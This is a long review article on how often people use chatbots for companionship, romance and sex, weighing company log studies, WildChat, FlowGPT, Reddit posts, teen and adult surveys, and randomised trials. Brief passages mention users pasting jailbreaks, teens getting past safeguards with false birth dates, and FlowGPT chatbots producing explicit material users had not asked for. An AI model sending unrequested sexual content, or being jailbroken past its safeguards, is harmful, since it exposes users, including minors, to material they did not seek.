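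The users have changed too. In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), OpenAI reported growth across age groups and in more countries, and said that people with typically feminine names now account for over half of use. We can't assume that roleplay has grown at the same rate, even though most of the companion users in the interview studies were women. The 0.4% figure covers a period that ended before GPT-5, the protests over GPT-4o and the introduction of ChatGPT's teen mode, so the share may be higher or lower now.

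A later Anthropic study of one million Claude conversations found that about 6% asked for personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a partner. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent*, 12% of those requests concerned relationships. That is about 0.7% of all conversations. The increase from 2.9% to 6% does not mean that emotional use doubled, because the newer category includes many questions about careers and money. It also includes requests for advice about a partner, which are very different from treating Claude as a partner.

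### From a share of messages to a number of people

In July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. If 0.4% of those were games and roleplay, even that small share came to 72 million messages a week. The number of people involved depends on how many of these messages each person sent.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all 72 million came from companion users and that these users sent nothing else. Call the category's share of messages *s*, here 0.004. Call *r* the number of messages a companion user sends for every message from another user. The share of users who have companions is then:

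*s* ÷ (*s* + *r* × (1 − *s*))

If companion users write as much as everyone else, *r* is 1 and the answer is 0.4%. Other values of *r* change the answer a lot.

| Companion users send | Messages each per week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many messages as others | About 3 | 3.9% | 27 million |
| The same number | About 26 | 0.4% | 2.8 million |
| Ten times as many | About 256 | 0.04% | 280,000 |

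The same 72 million messages could come from as many people as live in a large country or as few as live in a medium-sized city, depending on how many each person sends. Companion users also ask about things like recipes and tax forms, but only their roleplay messages count toward the total. If each user sent ten roleplay messages a week, there would be 7.2 million users, however much else they wrote.

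No single row of the table can be right, because the category mixes very different people. Someone who tries flirting with a pirate character for five minutes and never returns belongs at the top. Ayrin, who spent more than 20 hours a week with her ChatGPT boyfriend, would be near the bottom of the table or off it. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the proportion of people using ChatGPT for "parasocial relationships" was "very small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, but that description would fit any row.

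OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users but only 0.03% of messages showed signs of emotional reliance. This gap can arise even if attached users write as much as others, because a user counts once for the whole week, while only the messages that show attachment count towards the second figure. If these users sent an average number of messages, about a fifth of their messages showed signs of attachment.

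The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that even a good detector can raise many false alarms when something is this rare. If its system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would account for two-thirds of the 0.15%. Missed cases would instead make the estimate too low, and OpenAI expects its estimates to change as its methods improve.

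These 1.2 million people are also not the same group as companion users. Many of the people in the interview studies had spouses, jobs and friends, and would not meet OpenAI's definition. Someone else could depend on ChatGPT for every decision without treating it as a companion.

### A few people account for much of the emotional use

The best evidence on how unevenly emotional use is spread among users comes from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that also included a randomised trial. For the chat logs, the researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of "power users", if they weren't already in it, and followed them from then on. They compared this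 group with a random sample of voice users.

A language model then checked over three million conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name. Every sign appeared more often in power users' conversations than in the comparison group's, and some, including pet names, appeared more than twice as often.

Among about 6,000 ChatGPT power users who spoke mostly English, the majority showed most of the signs of emotional use in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Even among these heavy users, then, most were apparently using ChatGPT to look up information or for something similar.

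Emotional use did not usually increase over time either. The researchers fitted a trend line for each power user active on at least 14 days. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. The researchers can't tell why from the logs, since a person might start using more affectionate language because the chatbot encouraged it or because of a divorce.

In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most of the signs of emotional use appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. People may choose voice when they want company, or speaking aloud may make them more emotional. Either way, a study limited to text, as Anthropic's was, would miss some of the most emotional use.

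Phang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between people with and without custom instructions. That fits the survey by Skjuve and colleagues, in which most people customised their chatbots to get better practical help.

The study is better at finding people who seem to be struggling than people who are content. To save computing, the software first looked for broad signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence or problematic use. It searched for affection and pet names only if it found a relevant sign, and otherwise recorded them as absent. A user who calls her companion "darling" and shows no sign of distress could therefore be recorded as having no affectionate conversations.

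### Why WildChat contains so much sexual material

Data collected outside the companies looks very different. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website and collected the conversations with users' consent. They gathered more than a million between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 6.05% of users' messages, and 88.5% of those were sexual, or about 5.4% of all user messages.

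In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) later used a language model to classify the 573,453 English conversations by their opening exchanges. The model labelled 34% as requests for fiction and 10% as sexually explicit. About nine in ten of the explicit conversations were also labelled fiction.

The 10% estimate is probably a little low. The three researchers labelled 300 conversations by hand and found that 84% of those the model classified as explicit were explicit, but that it detected only 69% of the explicit conversations. Applying those rates to the whole collection gives about 12%, though this correction is rough because it is based on only 300 conversations.

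Gupta and colleagues distrust the companies' reports, which they say never mention erotic or pornographic content. They suggest that the companies may have included it in a broader category, and note that the companies have little financial reason to be open about it. The criticism is right about the ChatGPT paper, which doesn't list erotica in any of its 24 categories. It is too sweeping for Anthropic, which published a figure for romantic and sexual roleplay, but that figure excludes fiction, the source of most explicit material in WildChat.

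WildChat's users were unusual, so the 10% figure may not apply to ChatGPT and doesn't show that OpenAI is hiding the true rate. They needed no account, so they could ask for things they wouldn't want tied to their names without risking an account ban. The website belonged to Hugging Face, a hub for people who work with machine learning, and probably attracted technically minded users. Gupta and colleagues suggest that others came because their country had banned ChatGPT, they couldn't pay, or they wanted to test the model's limits. Zhao and colleagues found that many users had pasted in jailbreaks that matched, word for word, texts already circulating online.

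How chat logs are collected can greatly change the result. Zhao and colleagues ran the same moderation software on WildChat and on ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to share. It flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 0.16% in ShareGPT. People share clever answers and keep the rest private, so ShareGPT probably understates the share of such messages as much as WildChat overstates it.

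Heavy users distort WildChat even more than anonymity does. The researchers estimate that about 10,000 people asked for fiction. Just 2% of them, about 200 people, produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. One started nearly identical versions of the same fan story thousands of times over several months. Another held more than 900 conversations in eleven months, returning repeatedly to time travel and one Hollywood actor.

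When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction fell from 34% of the collection to 7.1%. The 10% for explicit material is also a share of conversations, so it too could fall if each user were counted once. For example, if 99 people each ask one question about homework and one person asks for 99 erotic stories, half the conversations are erotic, but only 1% of the users asked for erotica.

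Counting users in WildChat involves guesswork, because only a scrambled IP address identifies them. A person who wrote from home and from a library would look like two people. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses from the same region that sent very similar requests, which may sometimes have treated two strangers as one person because they copied the same text.

The choice of category also affects the figures, which differ across three analyses of the same collection. Zhao and colleagues put 61.9% of a sample of English conversations under "assisting or creative writing". The Washington Post, in an analysis summarised by Willison (2024), classed 21% of 458 requests as creative writing and roleplay. Gupta and colleagues' figure for fiction was 34%.

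WildChat is a poor source of evidence about companions. Users had no accounts, so the chatbot had no record of earlier visits unless the user pasted it in, and a persona could not easily last beyond one conversation. Most of the sexual material also seems to be stories, and someone who asks for a love scene between two video-game characters need not feel anything for the chatbot. Sexual chats are probably more common in WildChat than in ordinary ChatGPT use, and companionship is probably less common.

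People brought sexual requests in large numbers to general-purpose models when companion platforms were already available. Model updates changed the replies they got. In April and May 2023, the software flagged the chatbot's replies more often than the users' messages. After OpenAI updated the model that June, it flagged replies far less often.

### Sexual characters made by other users

Some people who want a sexual chatbot pick a ready-made character on FlowGPT, a website where members publish customised chatbots. They can also choose which language model runs the character. These conversations would be missing from the ChatGPT paper even if the model came from OpenAI, because Chatterji and colleagues counted only ChatGPT's consumer plans.

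In *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied FlowGPT chatbots tagged NSFW ("not safe for work"), a label that covers violent as well as sexual material. Because FlowGPT tailored search results to each account, the researchers searched from two accounts they had used regularly for over a month and two new ones. They found 950 chatbots in May 2024. Removing those with fewer than 1,000 conversations, no English description or no NSFW tag left 376, made by 190 people.

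By FlowGPT's count, these chatbots averaged about 70,000 conversations each, or some 26 million in total. The most common type was a character to talk to, ahead of story generators, image generators and chatbots advertised as doing anything. Many of the characters were fantasy figures to spend time with, often shown in a sexually explicit picture to attract users. A few hundred creators can evidently supply a very large audience, most of whom never have to write a persona or find a jailbreak themselves.

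Li and colleagues analysed 307 conversations that users had made public. Both sides produced sexual, violent and insulting content, and some chatbots generated explicit material even when the user had not asked for any. A teenager who opens such a character out of curiosity may therefore receive sexual content without requesting it.

The 307 conversations can't show how often this happens, because they came from 160 of the 376 chatbots and only from people willing to publish them. The study also can't show what share of FlowGPT is sexual or violent, because the researchers specifically searched for that kind of content.

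### What people post about on Reddit

Searching for words of attachment gives almost the opposite impression. For *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) collected 5,504 Reddit posts containing any of 21 phrases, such as "soulmate", "my chatbot" and "can't live without". Three language models from different companies sorted the posts, usually by majority vote. Fewer than half (2,500) were about the writer's own relationship with a chatbot, and the rest were most often about technical matters.

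The relationship itself was the main topic of 970 posts people wrote about their own chatbot. Of these, 452 were mainly about companionship and emotional support, 445 about romance and 73 about sex or erotic roleplay. The 73 posts about sex made up 7.5% of the posts about relationships and 2.9% of all posts about the writer's own chatbot. Many of the other posts were about things like lost memory, a changed personality or a fault in the app.

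Fabes takes this as evidence against the popular idea that chatbot companions are mainly sexual outlets. That is a fair description of what people discuss in these forums, but none of the 21 search phrases was about sex, so the search favoured tender posts over explicit ones. Each post could have only one main topic, so a long post about a loving relationship that included erotic roleplay would count as romance. Another 364 posts about the writer's own chatbot were classed as storytelling and roleplay, and some of that roleplay may have been erotic.

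Some forums also ban explicit material, and people who post about a chatbot's kindness may not want to describe their sex life to strangers. Fabes acknowledges both problems and limits the claim to what people choose to post about.

The forums are mostly for companion platforms such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi. Fabes combined r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, where most companions run on ChatGPT, with a smaller forum, and together they supplied only 424 of the 5,504 posts. ChatGPT's rules forbid erotica, so its users might well write about sex less often than Replika users do, or they might write about it more because the chatbot keeps refusing.

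## How common it is: surveys of adults and teenagers

Surveys count people instead of messages. They can cover every product a person uses, and they can include minors, whom OpenAI left out of its study of ChatGPT logs. But survey estimates of the share of Americans with some kind of romantic involvement with a chatbot range from about 2% to 28%. Much of that spread comes from how the pollsters worded their questions and whom they asked.

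### What teenagers told Pew

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). The polling company Ipsos found them through their parents, who belonged to its randomly recruited panel. In all, 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots. The examples in the question were ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.ai.

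Teenagers who used chatbots then answered the question "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" with a yes or no for each of eight purposes. The most common were searching for information (57% of all teenagers) and getting help with schoolwork (54%). Sixteen percent of all teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation, and 12% for emotional support or advice. Among chatbot users, those shares are 25% and 18%, so accurate news stories about the survey could give quite different numbers depending on which group they describe.

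Neither category shows whether someone has a chatbot companion. A girl who once asked ChatGPT how to make up with a friend could truthfully say she had used it for advice. A boy who talks to a chatbot girlfriend every night might say yes to casual conversation, emotional support, fun or all three. The questions Pew has published don't mention romance or sex, but it hasn't published all of them.

Teenagers could take part only if a parent agreed, and 449 eligible parents did not give permission. Some teenagers who took part may have worried that a parent would see their answers. Both problems could make the figures for private uses too low. Asking the parents instead would be worse, since only 51% said their teenager used chatbots and 28% weren't sure.

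### Why the 72% figure is probably too high

The most widely repeated figure about teenagers and companions, 72%, comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media report on a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the survey in April and May 2025. It drew 719 of the teenagers from a randomly recruited panel and 341 from a commercial panel of volunteers.

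The teenagers first read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The definition included Character.AI and Replika, and could also include ChatGPT or Claude when used as a companion, but excluded homework helpers and other tools that just answer questions. The teenagers then answered the question "How often do you interact with AI companions?" Of them, 72% had done so at least once, 52% did so at least a few times a month, and 13% did so daily.

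Michael Robb, who heads research at Common Sense Media and co-wrote the report, said the 72% figure was so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT (Klein, 2025, *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*). The report lists this possible confusion among its limitations. Robb still thought a lot of young people were using companions.

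Other surveys support his doubt. A few months later, only 64% of teenagers told Pew that they used any chatbot. Pew asked about current use, while Robb and Mann asked about ever having tried a companion, which could explain part of the gap between the 64% and their 72%. But in a later Common Sense Media survey, in March 2026, 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 said they had ever used a chatbot, or about 73% of the whole age group. If the 72% were right, almost every teenager who had ever tried a chatbot would have used one as a companion.

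Futurism also misunderstood the definition, telling readers that it covered chatbots with a persona, as opposed to general-use ones like ChatGPT. The text shown to teenagers allowed for both.

A second question in the survey is more useful, because it asked teenagers how they used or viewed companions. They could choose several answers:

| Answer | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|
| As a tool or program | 46% |
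| For conversation or social practice | 18% |
| For emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| For role-playing or imaginative scenarios | 12% |
| As a friend or best friend | 9% |
| For romantic or flirtatious interactions | 8% |

One in three teenagers chose at least one of the five social uses, which is a more believable figure for companion use in a broad sense, though it includes those who only practised small talk. Only 8% chose romance or flirting, equivalent to two students in a class of 25. Michigan Public's headline *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) combined that small group with everyone who had ever used a companion.

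Few teenagers seemed to be replacing their friends with AI companions. Among those who had used companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6%, or about 4% of all teenagers, spent more time with companions.

### Children as young as nine

For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, again finding them through parents in a randomly recruited panel. Two-thirds had used a chatbot, as had 58% of those aged 9 to 12, who are too young even for ChatGPT's teen mode.

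Of the children who used AI, 37% said they used it at least occasionally to discuss feelings or personal problems. Among those aged 16 and 17, the figure was 48%.

Combining the age groups and including teenagers who don't use AI, about 38% of people aged 13 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. That is three times Pew's 12% for emotional support or advice, only five months later. Use may have grown, but the questions also differ in ways that would widen the gap:

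- A teenager might happily say she had discussed a problem with AI but not that she had needed emotional support from it.
- The choices in the later survey ran from "almost constantly" to less than once a month, which makes it easy to report something done once or twice. Pew offered a plain yes or no.
- The later survey asked about AI in general, and its definition included search summaries and writing assistants as well as chatbots.

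Far fewer children regularly discussed feelings or problems with AI. About 13% of those who used AI did so at least once a week, which was 11% of all the children surveyed.

In the survey, 56% of children said they would talk first to a trusted adult about their feelings, while 32% chose a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever or never did. Common Sense Media warns that a single survey can't show whether AI use makes children lonelier or lonely children use more AI.

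### "They or a friend of theirs"

Another much-quoted figure is that one in five high-school students has had a romantic relationship with AI or knows someone who has. It comes from *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group. The group surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12 online between June and August 2025, using quotas to match the national population.

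Of the students, 19% reported that they "or a friend of theirs" had used AI for a romantic relationship during the past school year, and 42% reported use as a friend or companion. The report has no separate figures for the students themselves.

Including friends can raise the result a lot. Suppose each student knows the truth about a certain number of friends, and every student has the same independent chance of having had such a relationship. If that chance is *p* and each student knows about *k* friends, the share who say yes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k* + 1). Solving for 19% gives:

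| Friends each student knows about | Students who have had such a relationship themselves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19% |
| 3 | 5.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.9% |

The true share is higher than the table's figure for a given number of friends if students who date chatbots tend to be friends with one another, and lower if many students have heard a rumour about the same boy. Some students will also have counted a joke or a week of roleplay as a relationship. The 19% is compatible with anything from about one student in fifty to nearly one in five, though a share near the top of that range would mean students know almost nothing about their friends' chatbot use.

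Laird and colleagues also found that 32% of students who reported many uses of AI at their schools said that they or a friend had had a romantic relationship with AI, compared with 9% of those who reported few or no uses. The researchers present this as a possible risk of using AI in schools. Another possible explanation is that some students tend to say yes to whatever they are asked, which would make them more likely to report both school uses of AI and romantic relationships with it.

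### Surveys of adults

The most relevant survey of adults is *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It asked about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. In May 2026, the researchers used the polling firm YouGov's panel to find people who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven personal purposes, ranging from romantic chat to entertaining themselves.

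By this definition, 27% of US adults who use the internet were "AI companion users". The definition is very broad and would include someone who asked ChatGPT for a silly poem about a cat. One person counted as a companion user described AI as a tool like a search engine or calculator, and another found the idea of it being anything personal abhorrent.

The center then put more detailed questions to a sample of 1,000 such users, according to a summary by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026). Multiplying their answers by 27% gives rough shares of all online adults, and the share falls quickly as the description gets closer to a companion:

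| What the adults reported | Share of "companion users" | Share of online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the chatbot a friend | 31% | 8.4% |
| Use it when feeling lonely | 20% | 5.4% |
| Have given it a name | 19% | 5.1% |
| Use it to roleplay scenarios they might face | 17% | 4.6% |
| Use it for romantic chat | 9% | 2.4% |

The roleplay item would include rehearsing a job interview, so it is a poor measure of erotic roleplay. The romantic item gives the best available estimate for adults because it specifies an activity, a set of products and a six-month period. But it doesn't distinguish one evening of flirting from a two-year relationship, and it leaves out people who had sexual exchanges they wouldn't call romantic.

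In the same sample, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. This fits the view that people now have personal conversations with AI mainly on general-purpose chatbots. But the researchers selected only people who used general-purpose chatbots, so they would have missed someone who talked only to Replika.

Other surveys of adults give much higher figures. Talker Research, a commercial pollster, found that 15% of men and 8% of women in the US have had "flirty" conversations with a chatbot. These figures could include people who typed a chat-up line out of curiosity.

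According to Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*, the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies surveyed 2,431 US adults aged 18 to 30. Of those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly used chatbots that simulate a romantic partner, and another 20% to 30% had at least tried one.

This is hard to reconcile with the Elon survey, where 36% of online adults aged 18 to 29 counted as companion users. If 9% of those users used chatbots for romantic chat, as in the full sample, they would make up about 3% of the age group. Doubling the rate for young people would still give only 6% or 7%. People answering the question about simulated partners may have counted companion platforms that the Elon survey missed, but those platforms would have to be very popular among people who already have a partner.

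The highest figure comes from a survey by a counselling business. The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’* reported that 28% of respondents had had an "intimate or romantic" relationship with a chatbot, and that 54% had some kind of relationship with AI, which included treating it as a work colleague.

A survey of people's willingness to have an AI partner casts doubt on the 28% figure. Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) reports that only 8% of 1,000 US adults said in May 2026 that they were likely to consider one, while 88% said "not likely at all". Some people may have tried such a relationship and decided against another, but both surveys can be right only if most people who have had one feel that way.

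Here are the main results on romance side by side:

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Online adults | Romantic chat in the past six months, mostly with general-purpose chatbots | 2.4% |
| Robb and Mann | Ages 13 to 17 | Romantic or flirtatious interactions with a companion | 8% |
| Talker Research | Adults | Ever having a flirty conversation | 15% of men, 8% of women |
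| Utah Policy | Ages 18 to 30 with a partner | Regular use of a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner | 15% |
| Laird and colleagues | Grades 9 to 12 | A romantic relationship, their own or a friend's, in the past school year | 19% |
| The Independent | Adults | An "intimate or romantic" relationship | 28% |

Most participants in the interview studies were women, but in the surveys men were more likely than women to use chatbots this way. Men were nearly twice as likely to report flirting in the Talker poll, slightly more likely to have a simulated partner in the study of young couples, and more likely to be "companion users" in the Elon survey (30% against 24%). The difference may arise because women are more inclined to join forums and give interviews about their companions, or because more men try a flirtatious chat without forming a relationship.

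### How careless answers inflate rare behaviour

Even with perfectly worded questions, a survey can greatly overstate how common a rare behavior is. Some people click through without reading, and a few teenagers will say they have a chatbot girlfriend as a joke.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people whether they have a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Ten of them (1%) do, but 30 (3%) answer yes or no at random.

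- The other 970 answer honestly, and about 10 of them say yes.
- Of the 30 who answer at random, about 15 say yes.
- The survey therefore records about 25 people, or 2.5%, when the truth is 1%.

In general, if the true share is *p* and a share *c* of people answer at random, the survey reports *p* × (1 − *c*) + *c* ÷ 2. With 3% answering at random, a common behaviour comes out nearly right, while a rare one doesn't:

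| True share | Share the survey reports | Share of "yes" answers given at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 94% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 61% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 13% |
| 64% | 63.6% | 2% |

The last column matters if the pollster describes the people who said yes. If the true share is 1%, most of them weren't paying attention, so findings about their age, marriages or loneliness would mostly describe inattentive respondents rather than people with chatbot partners. Surveying 100,000 people instead of 1,000 wouldn't help, because the share of random answers would stay the same. The published margin of error doesn't account for this problem.

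Pollsters remove some bad interviews. McClain and colleagues dropped three because the respondents had skipped at least a third of the questions. Robb and Mann dropped 11 for skipping too many questions, finishing far too fast or giving the same answer throughout every grid of questions. In its 2026 survey, Common Sense Media dropped 10, two of them for finishing too fast. Such checks can't catch someone who clicks at random at a normal pace, or a teenager who is joking.

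The 3% is an assumption, and the error from careless answers depends on the question format. It is largest for yes-or-no questions like Pew's. When people tick items on a list, as in Robb and Mann's question about uses, a careless respondent may leave most of them blank, so the error is probably smaller.

People may also hide what they do. In the example above, if half the people in the honest group who had chatbot partners were too embarrassed to say yes, the survey would still report about 2%, twice the true share. But if nearly everyone paid attention and many were embarrassed, the result would be too low. You can't tell from a single percentage which error is larger.

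### The best-supported ranges

The best-supported estimate is that about 1% to 3% of online US adults have a romantic chat with a general-purpose chatbot over a six-month period. The upper end allows for sampling error in the Elon figure of 2.4%, and the lower end allows for some careless answers. This is compatible with the tiny share of romantic roleplay in the companies' logs, because someone who tries it for one evening counts in a six-month survey but adds very few messages to the logs. The surveys don't support an estimate of how many adults have lasting relationships with chatbots, because those with the clearest questions didn't ask how long the romance lasted.

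For Americans aged 13 to 17, the figures are less certain:

- **Any use of a chatbot:** about 64% to 75%.
- **Emotional support or discussing personal problems:** from 12% to nearly 40%, depending on the wording. Weekly use is probably nearer one in ten.
- **Romantic or flirtatious use of any chatbot:** about 3% to 10%. Sampling error alone puts Robb and Mann's 8% between roughly 6% and 10%. The lower end allows for jokes and careless answers, and fits the high-school survey if students know about five or six friends.

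None of the surveys of teenagers separates romance on ChatGPT or Grok from romance on Character.AI, so the share for general-purpose chatbots alone must be lower by an unknown amount. These ranges are for the United States and may not hold in countries with different laws and popular chatbots.

Surveys almost never ask minors about bypassing safeguards. Pew's published questions don't cover it, and neither do the findings in Common Sense Media's two reports. The closest question, in the 2026 survey, was whether a chatbot had ever shown children something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Among those who used chatbots, 17% said yes, and only a third of these had told a trusted adult the last time it happened. But the question didn't distinguish sexual material from violence or bad advice, or children who had asked about something harmless from those who had tried to get past a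 refusal.

It would help if surveys also asked which chatbot the teenager used, what age was listed on the account, whether the chatbot refused at first, and what the teenager did next. Without those answers, no one can tell how many of the teenagers who flirt with chatbots encountered a safeguard that failed, entered a false birth date, used a jailbreak, or moved to a service with looser rules.

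## Does companionship with a chatbot help or harm? Experiments and studies over time

A single survey can't show whether companions make people lonely or lonely people seek companions. Researchers can address this by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, or to either a chatbot or a diary. The groups then start out much alike, so a clear difference at the end most likely comes from the assignment.

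Several teams have run such trials with adults and university students. The trials lasted one to four weeks, and none assigned participants to romance or erotic roleplay, so they tested only a mild form of companionship.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

The MIT and OpenAI project that examined ChatGPT's voice logs also ran a four-week trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers compared the groups on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

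They found no significant effect of either assignment on any of the four, even though the conversations themselves differed between the groups.

The more widely repeated finding from this trial is that people who used the chatbot more did consistently worse. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding, like one from a survey, could also mean that doing worse led people to use the chatbot more. Suppose Marta's sister stops visiting on Sundays, and Marta feels lonelier and talks to Alder more. A researcher comparing her chat time with her loneliness score would find heavy use alongside loneliness, though the talking caused none of it. The same problem applies to the finding that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it, were more dependent on it.

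The null result does not rule out a small effect. About 330 people used each of the three modes, and with groups that small, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's score and the average). The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not have detected a change in loneliness or contentment that all the versions caused equally.

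### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

A larger trial varied how strongly the chatbot encouraged friendship. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it generated text. Adding the vector made the chatbot "relationship-seeking": it joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and took an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The researchers made five versions, with vector strengths from −1 to +1. They chose this method over a written instruction, which would have been simpler, because users can talk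 a chatbot out of following instructions. In a test where simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot |
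|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Finding it engaging | +7.4 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations, within the range of chance |

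The warm chatbots were more pleasant at first, but much of that advantage faded. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session and 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because they had grown to like the cold ones better. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations still rose over the month, and it rose faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking".

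Attachment peaked near the middle of the scale, at +0.5, and people found the warmest version somewhat off-putting. By the researchers' measurements, the typical model released in 2025 would score about +0.28, fairly close to that peak. This matters because most companionship happens on ordinary chatbots. A third of the participants had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial. Of those, 68% had used a general-purpose chatbot for it, and 5% had used a product built for companionship.

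Memory mattered less than users tend to believe. Half the participants had a chatbot that could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations. They noticed the difference, but it had little effect on attachment and none on well-being. A month of short chats is a weak test of memory, since nobody in the trial had years of shared history with the chatbot. Still, warmth seems to explain some of what users credit to memory, because even people whose chatbot had no memory rated the warm versions as more personalised.

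Kirk and colleagues also had half the participants talk about their feelings and personal lives, and the other half about UK policy. After four weeks, the first group's emotional health was very slightly lower than the second's, by 0.06 standard deviations. Talking about feelings may not have hurt anyone, though. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one session with the chatbot and then none for a month. Compared with them, the people who discussed policy had improved slightly and those who discussed feelings had not changed. This comparison is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

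### The case for benefit: comfort and practice

People with chatbot companions often say in interviews that they feel calmer and less alone, and experiments support part of this. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a caring chatbot daily for a week and measured their loneliness just before and just after each session. The average score fell from 36.6 before a session by 7.6 points, or about a fifth. Participants had expected less relief than they got. In another of the team's experiments, published with this one in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026, a chatbot eased loneliness about as well as talking to a person.

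Feeling less lonely after a session is a real benefit to someone who is alone late at night. But a score taken minutes after a pleasant conversation can't show whether the person is less lonely the following week. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, which had no chatbot to talk to. The researchers suggest that people may have seen the daily questions about how they felt as caring. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a business school's summary of the research, describes the chatbot's effect as temporary.

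A Canadian trial measured loneliness over a longer period and got a less encouraging result. According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. The students answered a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15. Only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, though students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after writing.

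Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, thinks conversations with Sam may have lacked the chance for students to give support as well as receive it. That's plausible, but the trial didn't test it separately. Students might also later meet a human partner on campus, which could have helped just as much.

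The two trials are compatible, because a conversation with a chatbot can lift someone's mood for an evening and still leave them no less lonely after two weeks. Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC trial's senior author, points out that first-year students are surrounded by people they could befriend, so a chatbot has to compete with them. She suggests that companions might be more useful to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. None of these trials focused on people who had hardly anyone else to talk to.

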